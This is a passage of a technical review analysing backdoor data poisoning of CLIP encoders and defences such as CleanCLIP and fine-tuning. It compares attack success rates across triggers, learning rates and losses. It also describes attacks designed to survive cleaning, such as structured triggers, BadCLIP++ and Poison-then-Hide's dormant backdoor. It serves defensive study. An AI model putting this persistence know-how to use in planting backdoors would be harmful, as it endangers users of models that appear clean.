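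A second experiment varied the size of the pretraining set while keeping the number of poisoned pairs at 1,500. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 24.66% for an encoder pretrained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million.

The description of this experiment is inconsistent about the self-supervised weight. It refers to the settings of the previous experiment, where the weight was 8, but then gives the weight as 1 and reports that raising it to 8 lowers the ASR from 24.66% to 14%. The 7.7% for 3 million pairs matches the earlier result at a weight of 8, while the result at a weight of 1 was 10.46%. The comparison at the same weight is therefore 24.66% against 10.46% at a weight of 1, or 14% against 7.7% at a weight of 8. At either weight, the surviving ASR was roughly twice as high for the encoder pretrained on a sixth of the data.

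Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the higher poisoning rate, 0.3% instead of 0.05%. But with the number of epochs fixed, an encoder pretrained on 500,000 pairs also gets a sixth as many weight updates, nearly all of them on clean data. The cause may instead be that the encoder has weaker features to rely on when fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor. If the poisoning rate is the cause, backdoors planted in a very large web scrape should be easier to remove than these. Nobody has tested that with an encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

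### Cleaning OpenAI's CLIP

Encoders with 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet have little practical use, so Bansal and colleagues also tried CleanCLIP on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs and which they had poisoned by further training. They cleaned it with 250,000 clean pairs and a starting learning rate of 0.000001, the same rate as for the poisoning.

The ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. CleanCLIP therefore works on a much stronger encoder, but it left more of the backdoor than it did in the CC3M models, despite using 2.5 times as many clean pairs. The learning rate, a tenth of the default, may be part of the reason.

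This test on OpenAI's CLIP has no run with the contrastive loss alone, so the published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the self-supervised loss and how much from further training on clean pairs. This matters more for OpenAI's CLIP than for the CC3M models, because its backdoor came from a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate and might be easier to overwrite.

Singh and colleagues later repeated the test with their own poisoned versions of OpenAI's CLIP. They also used 250,000 CC3M pairs, but trained for only 5 epochs in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.00002.

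| Source | Image encoder | Trigger | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | noise patch | 94.6% → 17% | 58.4% → 57% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | noise patch | 99.2% → 14.5% | 57.5% → 53.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Blended noise | 99.4% → 19.5% | 57.7% → 53.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | WaNet | 99.2% → 0.0% | 57.7% → 52.9% |
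| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | noise patch | 89.9% → 6.4% | 59.6% → 55.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Blended noise | 50.9% → 0.1% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

These results confirm that CleanCLIP removes most of the effect of the standard triggers, including from a transformer encoder. Clean accuracy fell by about four to five points, compared with 1.4 in the 2023 test. The learning rate was twenty times as high, which probably explains much of the difference.

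The ranking of triggers by how well they survive fine-tuning is less stable. On the ResNet-50, Blended noise survived slightly better than the noise patch, so patches may outlast other triggers only when clean data are scarce. WaNet was again the easiest to remove.

### Why does the same loss fail during pretraining?

The combined loss can clean a poisoned encoder, but it didn't reliably stop backdoors from forming when Bansal and colleagues used it to pretrain new encoders on the poisoned data. The ASR was 90.72% for BadNet, 99.16% for Blended and 88.42% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack failed, at 0.01%.

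The main difference is that the poisoned pairs are still in the data, so over 64 epochs the contrastive loss pulls triggered images towards banana captions 96,000 times. Fine-tuning on clean pairs does nothing to rebuild the association once other changes have weakened it.

The self-supervised loss doesn't counteract the backdoor during pretraining either. When a dog photo contains the patch, its altered copy usually contains a distorted version of the patch. The encoder can place both images near the banana captions and keep both losses low. It may even learn to recognise the trigger after rotation or a change of colour, which would make the backdoor more robust.

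One part of the loss pushes each image away from altered copies of the other images in its batch. This could break up the cluster of triggered images, but two of them almost never land in the same batch. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million and a batch size of 128, an average batch contains 0.064 triggered images, and only about one batch in 500 contains two or more.

The label-consistent attack fits this explanation. Its captions already match the images, so the encoder can fit the pairs by recognising bananas and has little need to learn the patch.

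Two further experiments suggest that part of the poisoned set is enough to maintain a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues pretrained an encoder on 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of which had the Blended trigger. At epoch 8, they marked the 5,000 pairs with the highest image-caption similarity as suspicious and trained the model to unlearn them. These included 368 of the poisoned pairs, and the remaining 632 kept the attack success rate at 98.53%. With the WaNet trigger, the same method found 168 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs, and the attack success rate was 99.35%.

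They chose pairs with high similarity because the encoder had learned the poisoned pairs early. In models trained with 300 poisoned pairs, image-caption similarity rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. This appears to contradict the argument by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, described earlier, that encoders learn poisoned pairs slowly at first. Both could be true if the encoder learns the trigger slowly in the first few passes and then quickly, but the two groups used different training recipes, and neither tested the other's recipe.

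Pretraining with both the contrastive and self-supervised losses can also make later cleaning harder. Verma and colleagues pretrained encoders on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs, some with both losses and some with the contrastive loss alone. CleanCLIP worked on the encoders trained with the contrastive loss alone, but even after extensive tuning, it could not remove the backdoor from the others without a significant loss of accuracy. Those encoders may have already learned to respond to the trigger in distorted images, in which case CleanCLIP would be repeating a kind of training that had failed to prevent the backdoor. Distorted images would also produce smaller gradients in these encoders than in ones trained with the contrastive loss alone, because they had already been trained on such images.

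Verma and colleagues found that the added loss raised zero-shot accuracy, which gives developers a reason to use it. In the 2023 experiments, however, the loss lowered accuracy in the BadNet model (from 19.06% to 16.62%) and the WaNet model, and left it about the same in the Blended model. Whether the loss improves accuracy evidently depends on the training recipe.

CleanCLIP worked on the triggers and models of 2023, mostly random noise and warps in encoders pretrained with the contrastive loss alone. Singh and colleagues have since shown that structured triggers often survive it, and they attribute the cleaning they did see to the learning rate rather than the self-supervised loss.

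## Does supervised fine-tuning on labelled images erase the backdoor?

Supervised fine-tuning on as few as 5,000 clean labelled images reduced the attack success rate to about 0% in the encoders that Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned CC3M data. The labels may not explain this drop, because the fine-tuning also used ten times the learning rate of their contrastive cleaning. Few experiments cover stronger CLIP encoders, and at least one attack designed to survive supervised fine-tuning does so.

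### The 2023 experiment

Bansal and colleagues took encoders trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs and fine-tuned the image encoder as a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained on 50 random training images per class for 10 epochs in batches of 64. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first 500 updates and then declined. They also tried 5 and 10 images per class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with clean accuracy in brackets.

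| Attack | Before | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% (19.06%) | 0% (12.43%) | 0% (21.88%) | 0% (40.86%) |
| Blended | 99.45% (18.33%) | 0% (12.88%) | 0% (21.82%) | 0% (41.34%) |
| WaNet | 99.17% (18.83%) | 0% (12.81%) | 0% (21.86%) | 0% (40.43%) |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% (19.33%) | 0% (12.7%) | 0% (21.85%) | 0.17% (41.42%) |

More labelled images made the classifier more accurate but did not change the attack success rate (ASR). CleanCLIP, by contrast, left the BadNet ASR above 50% with 50,000 clean image-text pairs.

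After supervised fine-tuning, the BadNet attack success rate (ASR) showed no trend with either the number of poisoned pairs or the size of the pretraining set. The ASR was 0.15% for an encoder poisoned with 75 pairs, 0.13% for 300 and 0% for 1,500. When Bansal and colleagues kept 1,500 poisoned pairs and varied the size of the pretraining set, the ASR was 0.03% for 500,000 pairs, 0.24% for 1.5 million and 0% for 3 million.

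The reported zeros may be rounded. The paper gives the average of 0%, 0%, 0% and 0.17% as 0%, so a reported 0% could include about 20 of the 50,000 test images classified as "banana". A clean classifier with 41% accuracy misclassifies about 29,500 of those images, or about 30 per class if the errors are spread evenly. The trigger therefore no longer produced "banana" more often than ordinary errors would.

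### What does a 0% success rate show about the encoder?

Supervised fine-tuning changes the encoder and also replaces the class captions with a new classification layer. The new layer alone can't explain the loss of the backdoor, because a linear probe has one too, and Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 89.81% when they trained a probe on a frozen BadNet encoder. Clean accuracy was about 40% in both cases, so updating the encoder's weights removed the attack while barely improving the classifier. The comparison isn't perfect, since the probe may have used a different number of images.

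Bansal and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting. For the smallest training sets, they suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new.

The embeddings only partly support this. For the Blended trigger, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average distance between an image and its triggered copy from 1.62 to 0.71, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.19 to about 0.65. The triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster. But the distance was still larger than in a clean encoder (0.4) or after CleanCLIP (0.57), even though supervised fine-tuning had a lower ASR than CleanCLIP, 0% against 9.8%.

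The remaining distance could be a trace of the backdoor or a side effect of training a classifier. CleanCLIP pulls each image's embedding towards that of a distorted copy, while the cross-entropy loss has no such term, so a classifier may be more sensitive to noise. Giving an unpoisoned encoder the same supervised fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations. If its distance also rose to about 0.7, the distance would not show whether the backdoor remained. Bansal and colleagues report the distance only for a clean encoder without this training.

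A classifier can also have a low ASR and still misclassify most triggered images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, measured ASR and accuracy for a linear probe on a version of OpenAI's CLIP with a Blended backdoor. The ASR was 5.52%, but the probe classified only 14.94% of triggered images correctly, compared with 59.69% of clean ones. A clean CLIP model classified 54.16% of the triggered images correctly. The backdoored model's probe therefore assigned most triggered images to wrong classes other than the target. The same could have happened in the 2023 experiment, which has no figure for accuracy on triggered images.

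A backdoor can return after its ASR has fallen. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) removed the least active channels from backdoored ResNet-50 classifiers, which cut the ASR from about 87% to 20%. Further fine-tuning on clean data raised it to about 48%. These classifiers were not CLIP encoders and their backdoor was built to withstand fine-tuning, but the result shows that the association can remain when the ASR is low. Researchers could test the 2023 encoders for a remaining association by training them briefly on a few poisoned images and checking whether they relearn the backdoor faster than a clean encoder learns it.

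### Labels or learning rate?

Plain contrastive fine-tuning left the ASR at 98% or more for three of the four attacks. Supervised fine-tuning differs from it in much more than the loss, so using labels instead of captions may not explain why it removes backdoors.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Weight updates | about 7,800 | about 15,600 |
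| Training data | ImageNet images, from outside the pretraining set | CC3M pairs, already used in pretraining |
| Weights trained | image encoder and new layer | both encoders |
| Classes at test time | new layer | captions |

Both use the AdamW optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. The sum of the learning rates over a run therefore gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. With these schedules the average learning rate is about half the maximum, so for $S$ updates

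$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\eta_s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\,S$$

This gives 0.39 for the main supervised run and 0.078 for the contrastive one. The supervised run could move the weights five times as far with half as many updates, which might be enough to explain the difference in attack success rate.

The smaller supervised runs make that explanation less convincing. If they used the same settings, 10,000 images gave about 1,560 updates and a sum of 0.078, the same as the contrastive run. With 5,000 images the sum was only 0.039, and the ASR was still 0%. But the sum reflects how far the weights moved only if successive updates point the same way. If they point in random directions, the distance grows with the square root of the number of updates, and the 5,000-image run would have moved about twice as far as the contrastive run.

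CleanCLIP also partly tests whether a high learning rate is enough to erase the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues cleaned their BadNet model with MSCOCO pairs at a learning rate of 0.0005, five times that of supervised fine-tuning, and with at least as many updates. The ASR was still 29.31%, so a high learning rate alone evidently doesn't guarantee a score near zero. With pairs from SBU Captions at the same settings, the ASR was 2.5%, so the data matter too. Both tests still used a banana caption, which the model had originally learned to match to the trigger.

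The supervised loss is likely to change the encoder more than the contrastive loss. A new classification layer with random weights starts with a loss of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000 (the number of classes), however good the encoder is. Training must reorganise the embeddings around classes, whereas contrastive training on familiar CC3M pairs has little left to correct. The supervised loss also doesn't use captions, so nothing preserves the alignment between images and text that the original attack relied on. These differences could plausibly explain a benefit from labels, but the 2023 comparison doesn't test whether they do.

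### An experiment that would separate the two

A fair comparison of cross-entropy and contrastive fine-tuning would start every run from the same poisoned encoder and use the same 50,000 ImageNet images. One group of runs would train on the labels with cross-entropy. The other would train with the contrastive loss on captions made from the labels, such as "a photo of a dog". Both groups would use learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001, with the same batch size and number of updates, and the text encoder would stay frozen.

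If both losses erased the backdoor at the high learning rate but not at the low one, the learning rate would be the main cause. If cross-entropy erased it at both rates and the contrastive loss at neither, the labels would be the main cause. If the results were mixed, it would be necessary to test more learning rates and to compare the encoders after their weights had moved equally far.

The test must also be the same for every encoder. Fitting a new linear probe to each frozen encoder would avoid scoring some encoders with a trained layer and others with captions. A zero-shot test with the original text encoder would show whether the image encoder still matches triggered images to the banana caption. Both tests should measure accuracy on triggered images. An unpoisoned encoder should also go through the same fine-tuning, to show what the fine-tuning does when there is no backdoor.

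This would take little compute by the standards of the field. Each run would process 500,000 images, compared with 192 million pairs in the original pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues have published their code and checkpoints. Repeating each run with several random seeds would also be practical, which matters because their published results come from single runs.

### Stronger CLIP encoders

The 2023 encoders had only 19% zero-shot accuracy, so supervised fine-tuning had a lot to improve. OpenAI's CLIP already performs well on ImageNet and might need much smaller changes, which could leave more of a backdoor in place. Users also have a reason to choose a low learning rate for such a model, to keep what it has learned.

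Few experiments test this. Zhang and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's CLIP with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, using six attacks. Before any defence, the attack success rate with the ViT-B/32 image encoder ranged from 60% to almost 100%. Their main comparison covers CleanCLIP, a linear probe and their own prompt-tuning method, none of which trains the encoder's weights on labelled images.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned whole CLIP encoders on labelled images. But the attacker in their study controlled the training, so their results, described below, are weak evidence about encoders backdoored through poisoned image-caption pairs.

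Papers that propose new attacks often test them against a defence called "FT", which may mean further contrastive training rather than training on labels. *BadCLIP++*, a 2026 successor to the BadCLIP attack, reports an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences. It groups FT with CleanCLIP, which trains on image-caption pairs, so this figure isn't evidence that the backdoor survives supervised fine-tuning. The paper also gives a proof that clean training and the backdoor push the weights in compatible directions, but the proof applies only near the poisoned weights, and training at a high learning rate may move the weights out of that region.

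### Updating only part of the model

Users with little data or memory often freeze most of the model's weights during fine-tuning, and a backdoor in the frozen weights may survive.

Research on other encoders shows that training the whole model can weaken a backdoor far more than training only a new classifier. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with the method from *BadEncoder*. The ASR was 99.8% when only a new classifier was trained on STL-10. Training the whole model reduced it to 12.7% within one epoch, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result for an older attack, Latent Backdoor, whose ASR drops from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes all layers.

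Language models provide a looser analogy. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a backdoored model that had learned to classify the sentiment of sentences and was then trained further on mathematics and programming. Updating all its weights reduced the ASR to 67%, while freezing some of them kept it at 100%. The ASR also stayed at 100% when all the weights were updated but the training data included clean examples of the sentiment task. Accuracy on that task was 87.79% with those examples and 80.83% without them, so the backdoor weakened along with the model's performance on the task. This fits the idea of forgetting as a side effect, although the attack was designed to persist.

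For CLIP itself, the best evidence comes from visual prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and trains vectors inserted among its internal image representations. Zhang and colleagues found that training these vectors on clean labelled images with cross-entropy was an ineffective defence. When a language model used the backdoored encoder to describe images, the attack succeeded 81.21% of the time after tuning, compared with 95.12% before.

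They then added a loss that pushes the internal features away from those of the original backdoored encoder:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the new and original features across several layers, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Minimising the sum forces the features to change, while the cross-entropy term keeps features that help classify clean images. Training only 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP has reduced the zero-shot ASR on ImageNet to 2.76% for BadCLIP and to at most 0.11% for the other five attacks.

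The added loss pushes features away from the poisoned ones without using any information about the trigger. Weakening it raised both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. All the runs used labels and cross-entropy, so the backdoor's survival depended on how far training moved the features. This suggests that fine-tuning on labelled data would also leave a backdoor in place if the learning rate were too low to move the features much. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on prompts, not on the encoder's weights.

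Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between prompt tuning and a full update. It leaves each chosen weight matrix $W$ in place and trains a small correction,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. The correction can therefore change the matrix in only a few directions. If the backdoor depends on others, LoRA may leave it intact. Jin and colleagues ran LoRA once, on a small ResNet-18 that classified digits. It trained 2.54% of the parameters and left an ASR of 54.98%, almost the same as the 54.10% after full fine-tuning. Since their attack also survives full fine-tuning, the run can't show whether LoRA would preserve a backdoor that a full update removes. LoRA on a CLIP encoder poisoned through image-caption pairs appears to be untested.

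### When the new task has no target class

ImageNet contains bananas, so the 2023 fine-tuning sets always included clean examples of the target class. These may have helped erase the backdoor by teaching the classifier what a banana looks like without the patch. Fine-tuning on skin lesions would provide no such examples, and the ASR would be meaningless, as with a linear probe.

Prompt tuning avoids this problem because it keeps the text encoder, which can still encode a banana caption after training. Zhang and colleagues removed the target class from their tuning data and tested the model on all classes. With their added loss, the ASR on ImageNet was at most 0.01% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and 3.39% for BadCLIP. This method evidently did not need clean examples of the target class. The result may not extend to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no loss designed to move the features.

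### A backdoor designed to survive

Unlike the usual backdoor, the one in *Poison-then-Hide* is meant to be inactive at release and to become active when the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training of the published model and has images from the same kind of task as the user's. The attacker first optimises a faint whole-image trigger against ten simulated fine-tuned models. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the user's likely task, and finally suppresses its response to the trigger.

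The CLIP test started from an image encoder that had already received supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet. The simulated user then trained the whole model on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the attacker's target. The average attack success rate rose from 6.11% to 60.41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 points either way. Accuracy on clean images was 95.10%, so the user would have had little reason to suspect the model.

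After fine-tuning, three earlier targeted attacks had attack success rates (ASRs) of about 2%, roughly the share of RESISC images that really show parking lots. One of them, FAB, had an ASR of 99.96% before fine-tuning, but the model's clean accuracy was then only 2.11%, about what it would be if the model labelled every image a parking lot. The drop in ASR may therefore not show that fine-tuning erased a working backdoor. The ASR of NeuBA, an attack that counts any misclassification as a success, fell from 98.12% to 9.29%, but its model had also misclassified 98% of clean images before fine-tuning.

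A backdoor seems more likely to survive fine-tuning if the model has already learned the user's task. Among ResNet-50 models with similarly strong backdoors, those that performed better on RESISC before fine-tuning tended to have a higher attack success rate afterward, with a correlation of 0.54. Clean training has less to change in a model that already performs the task, which would explain why more of the backdoor survives.

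The loss of ImageNet accuracy during fine-tuning was a poor guide to how well the backdoor worked afterwards. Fine-tuning on RESISC reduced the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.58% to 28.96%, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.05%. The CLIP encoder kept almost all of its ImageNet accuracy but had a lower ASR. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack because its representations shift more during fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with CLIP losing much less accuracy than the ResNet-50.

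The attack has limits. In tests with ResNet-18, a backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers had almost no effect after the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. In another test, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 0% when the user's data included trigger-free, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned. The attack also requires control over the loss and the final weights, so someone who only adds captioned images to a web scrape couldn't carry it out.

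## Why does the same cleaning work on some backdoors and fail on others?

CleanCLIP's success depends heavily on what the trigger looks like. With identical settings, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.5% for a patch of random noise and 62.3% for a striped patch of the same size. Backdoors are also harder to remove if the encoder learned them under a different training loss, or if the attacker optimised the trigger against a CLIP model. The cleaning settings can matter just as much. Two groups applied CleanCLIP to the same poisoned model and measured ASRs of 40.1% and 89.6%.

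### Noise, stripes, triangles and text

Singh and colleagues poisoned and cleaned OpenAI's CLIP with the recipes described earlier and changed only the trigger. Their striped patch is 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as the noise patch, and has one-pixel-wide stripes in fully saturated colours, black or white. For the Blended attack, they made overlays of faint stripes (3% of each pixel value), low-contrast triangles (15%) and the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red. The usual noise overlay makes up 20% of each pixel value.

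The table gives the zero-shot ASR on ImageNet before and after CleanCLIP.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% → 14.5% | 89.9% → 6.4% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% → 62.3% | 99.1% → 86.8% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% → 19.5% | 50.9% → 0.1% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% → 61.8% | 99.8% → 15.2% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% → 48.7% | 99.7% → 91.4% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% → 42.4% | 99.8% → 62.9% |

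Every structured trigger survived cleaning better than its noise counterpart. Clean accuracy after cleaning was nearly the same for all six triggers, at about 53% on the ResNet-50 and 55% on the ViT-B/32, so the cleaning was not weaker on the models with structured triggers.

The two patches give the fairest comparison because they have the same size and placement. The overlays also differ in opacity, and on the ViT-B/32 the noise overlay's backdoor was much weaker before cleaning.

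Structured triggers also survived in other models. After CleanCLIP, the ASR on ViT-L/14 was still 84.5% for a striped patch and 83.4% for a text overlay. On SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, the figures were 56.8% and 87.6%.

Which structured trigger survives cleaning best depends on the encoder. The striped overlay survived better than the triangles on the ResNet-50 but far worse on the ViT-B/32. He et al. found that patches and whole-image triggers affect different parts of CLIP, but that can't explain this reversal, because stripes and triangles both cover the whole image.

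The target label matters too. After CleanCLIP, the striped patch on the ResNet-50 still had an ASR of 37.7% when the target was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". The backdoor was also easier to remove when there were fewer poisoned pairs. At half the usual poisoning rate, the ASR for "banana" was 40%.

Some of this variation may be chance. Singh and colleagues don't report repeated CleanCLIP runs, but three runs of their own cleaning method on the striped patch had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. A spread that large could explain small differences between triggers, but not the 48-point gap between noise and stripes.

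### Do the altered images decide which triggers disappear?

Singh and colleagues hypothesize that CleanCLIP removes triggers that resemble the alterations it makes to its training images. The self-supervised loss pulls images with those triggers directly back towards their originals, while the embeddings of images with other triggers change only as a side effect.

To test this, Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations and cleaned two poisoned ResNet-50 models again.

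| Backdoor | ASR with usual alterations | ASR with stripes added |
|---|---|---|
| Striped overlay | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Text overlay | 42.4% | 34.6% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point in both models. The striped backdoor's attack success rate also fell in caption retrieval, from 76.0% to 1.4%.

This is good evidence that an alteration resembling the trigger is enough to remove the backdoor. But the effect generalises poorly, since training with stripes barely weakened the text trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess its general form from the many patterns an attacker could choose.

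When a defender adds stripes to a clean image, only the altered copy has them, so the encoder has to learn to ignore them. The same loss failed in pretraining on poisoned data, where the trigger was usually in both images.

The test is weaker evidence about why noise triggers are easy to remove. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP's alterations already include random noise, but none of the operations in AutoAugment, the collection it uses, adds random noise. They are mainly rotations, shears and changes to colour, contrast and sharpness. Some of them, such as sharpening an image or reducing its number of colour levels, disturb fine detail, and an encoder that learns to ignore those changes may also respond less to noise. Removing such operations from AutoAugment and cleaning a noise backdoor again would test this.

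### How much of the cleaning comes from the learning rate?

Singh and colleagues also make the stronger claim that CleanCLIP works only when a high learning rate moves the weights far from their poisoned values, and that its self-supervised loss contributes nothing. Their evidence comes from the ResNet-50 backdoored with the striped patch, which had an ASR of 99.8% and a clean accuracy of 57.6% before cleaning.

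| Highest learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Sum of learning rates | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 256 | 0.024 | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 512 | 0.024 | 79.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 256 | 0.049 | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 256 | 0.098 | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 256 | 0.073 | 16.8% | 49.8% |

The sum is half the highest learning rate times the number of updates, the same rough estimate used above for supervised fine-tuning. The ASR generally falls as the sum rises, which fits the idea that the encoder forgets the backdoor as its weights move. But the run with the largest sum did not have the lowest ASR. Five epochs at 0.00003 removed more of the backdoor than ten at 0.00002, with the same clean accuracy, so larger updates may help in some way besides letting the weights move farther in total.

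Singh and colleagues also raised the weight of the self-supervised loss to as much as 1,000, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed about the same, even when the weight was large enough to reduce clean accuracy. At 1,000, the encoder trains almost entirely on the self-supervised loss. That loss alone had reduced the ASR of a noise patch to 0.9% in Bansal and colleagues' CC3M encoders.

In these results, the self-supervised loss did little against the striped patch, but it worked better on other triggers. In the test with added stripes, it removed a striped overlay almost completely without an increase in the learning rate. The noise patch also fell to 14.5% at the learning rate that left the striped patch at 62.3%.

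Verma and colleagues compared the losses more directly for noise patches. They cleaned each poisoned encoder with the contrastive loss, the self-supervised loss and the sum of the two, at many learning rates. Either loss alone reduced the ASR only with a significant drop in accuracy. In encoders pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, the combined loss removed the backdoor without that drop. The self-supervised loss therefore does help against noise patches, and a high learning rate does not fully replace it.

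A high learning rate probably weakens many kinds of backdoor but also lowers accuracy, while the self-supervised loss removes the triggers covered by its alterations to the training examples, with little loss of accuracy.

### Are triggered images recognised again?

Singh and colleagues also measured how well the cleaned models recognise triggered images by counting how often the top-ranked caption was correct in MSCOCO caption retrieval. The results below are for the ResNet-50.

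| Trigger | Triggered images, before cleaning | Triggered images, after CleanCLIP | Clean images, after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 1.1% | 32.5% | 44.3% |
| Striped patch | 0.3% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| Noise overlay | 0.5% | 18.4% | 44.3% |
| Striped overlay | 0.9% | 8.6% | 44.5% |
| WaNet | 0.0% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

WaNet shows the gap most clearly. After cleaning, its ASR on ImageNet was 0.0%, but the model found a correct caption for only about half as many warped images as clean ones. Part of that loss may come from the warping itself, which could confuse an unpoisoned encoder too. The noise patch covers only half a percent of the image, so its remaining effect is harder to attribute to the patch hiding image content. Running an unpoisoned encoder on the same triggered images would show how much of each loss is due to the backdoor.

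### The training loss used while the backdoor forms

Verma and colleagues' comparison of pretraining losses used ResNet-50 encoders trained from scratch for 64 epochs. One training set was CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The other was CC6M, which contained six million pairs from a larger collection of captioned web images, with 3,000 of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was the usual noise patch, and the target "banana". All the encoders had an ASR above 99%.

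They then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, at 8 to 14 learning rates, and measured ASR and accuracy after every epoch. This gave 160 to 280 candidate models for each encoder. They counted a candidate as clean if its ASR was at most 5% and reported the most accurate clean one.

| Pretraining data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before cleaning | Best accuracy with ASR of 5% or less |
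|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | contrastive | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| CC3M | contrastive and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| CC6M | contrastive | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| CC6M | contrastive and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

CleanCLIP could lower the attack success rate without reducing accuracy when the encoder had been trained with the contrastive loss alone. When the encoder had also been trained with the added loss, CleanCLIP could still lower the attack success rate, but the encoder lost 17% of its original accuracy on CC3M and 45% on CC6M.

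The added loss usually produced more accurate encoders, but Verma and colleagues chose pairs whose accuracy was similar before cleaning, so higher accuracy does not explain why the encoders trained with both losses were harder to clean. They did not control for batch size, which was 256 for the contrastive loss alone and 128 for both losses. Over 64 epochs, the encoders trained with both losses therefore received twice as many weight updates, which could have embedded the backdoor more firmly.

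Verma and colleagues describe the link between the pretraining loss and the difficulty of cleaning as a correlation. The earlier explanation, that encoders pretrained with both losses already respond to distorted triggers, fits the results, but it doesn't predict that cleaning would reduce accuracy so much more on CC6M. The CC6M encoder was trained on twice as many poisoned pairs, and each result comes from a single encoder.

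The pattern also appeared in OpenAI's CLIP. Verma and colleagues poisoned it by training it further on CC6M at a very low learning rate, which left its accuracy at about 60%. The ASR was 99% after training with the contrastive loss alone and 90% after training with both losses. When CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to 5%, the first model lost 17% of its accuracy and the second lost 33%. The backdoor learned with both losses was weaker before cleaning but harder to remove. OpenAI had trained the starting model with the contrastive loss alone, so the loss that seems to matter is the one used while the backdoor forms.

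The 17% loss of accuracy is also a reason for caution about earlier results on OpenAI's CLIP. The cleaning methods of Bansal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues reduced accuracy less, but left ASRs of 17% and 14.5% for the noise patch. Removing the rest of the backdoor seems to cause most of the accuracy loss.

The label-consistent attack showed a similar contrast: cleaning raised accuracy by 10% of its original value in the model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, but lowered it by 16% in the model pretrained with both losses. The drop implies that a backdoor had formed in the second model, yet in Bansal and colleagues' experiments the same attack failed during pretraining with both losses. The recipes differ in learning rate, among other things, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

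All of these results are best cases, because Verma and colleagues could choose among hundreds of candidates by measuring the attack success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it.

### Triggers optimised against a model

Two features of BadCLIP, the 2024 attack described earlier, plausibly help it survive cleaning. In the embedding space, its triggered images land near real photos of bananas, and clean training has to preserve that region to keep recognising bananas. The attack is also designed to keep the poisoned weights close to the original ones. If poisoning has barely changed the encoder's ordinary behaviour, clean pairs produce only small corrections.

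The proof in *BadCLIP++*, the 2026 successor, gives this argument a mathematical form. If triggered images lie close enough to the centre of the target class, and the model separates the classes by a wide enough margin, then near the poisoned weights

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{clean}}, \nabla L_{\text{bd}}\rangle \geq 0$$

A small step on clean data then doesn't raise the backdoor loss, apart from effects of the curvature of the loss.

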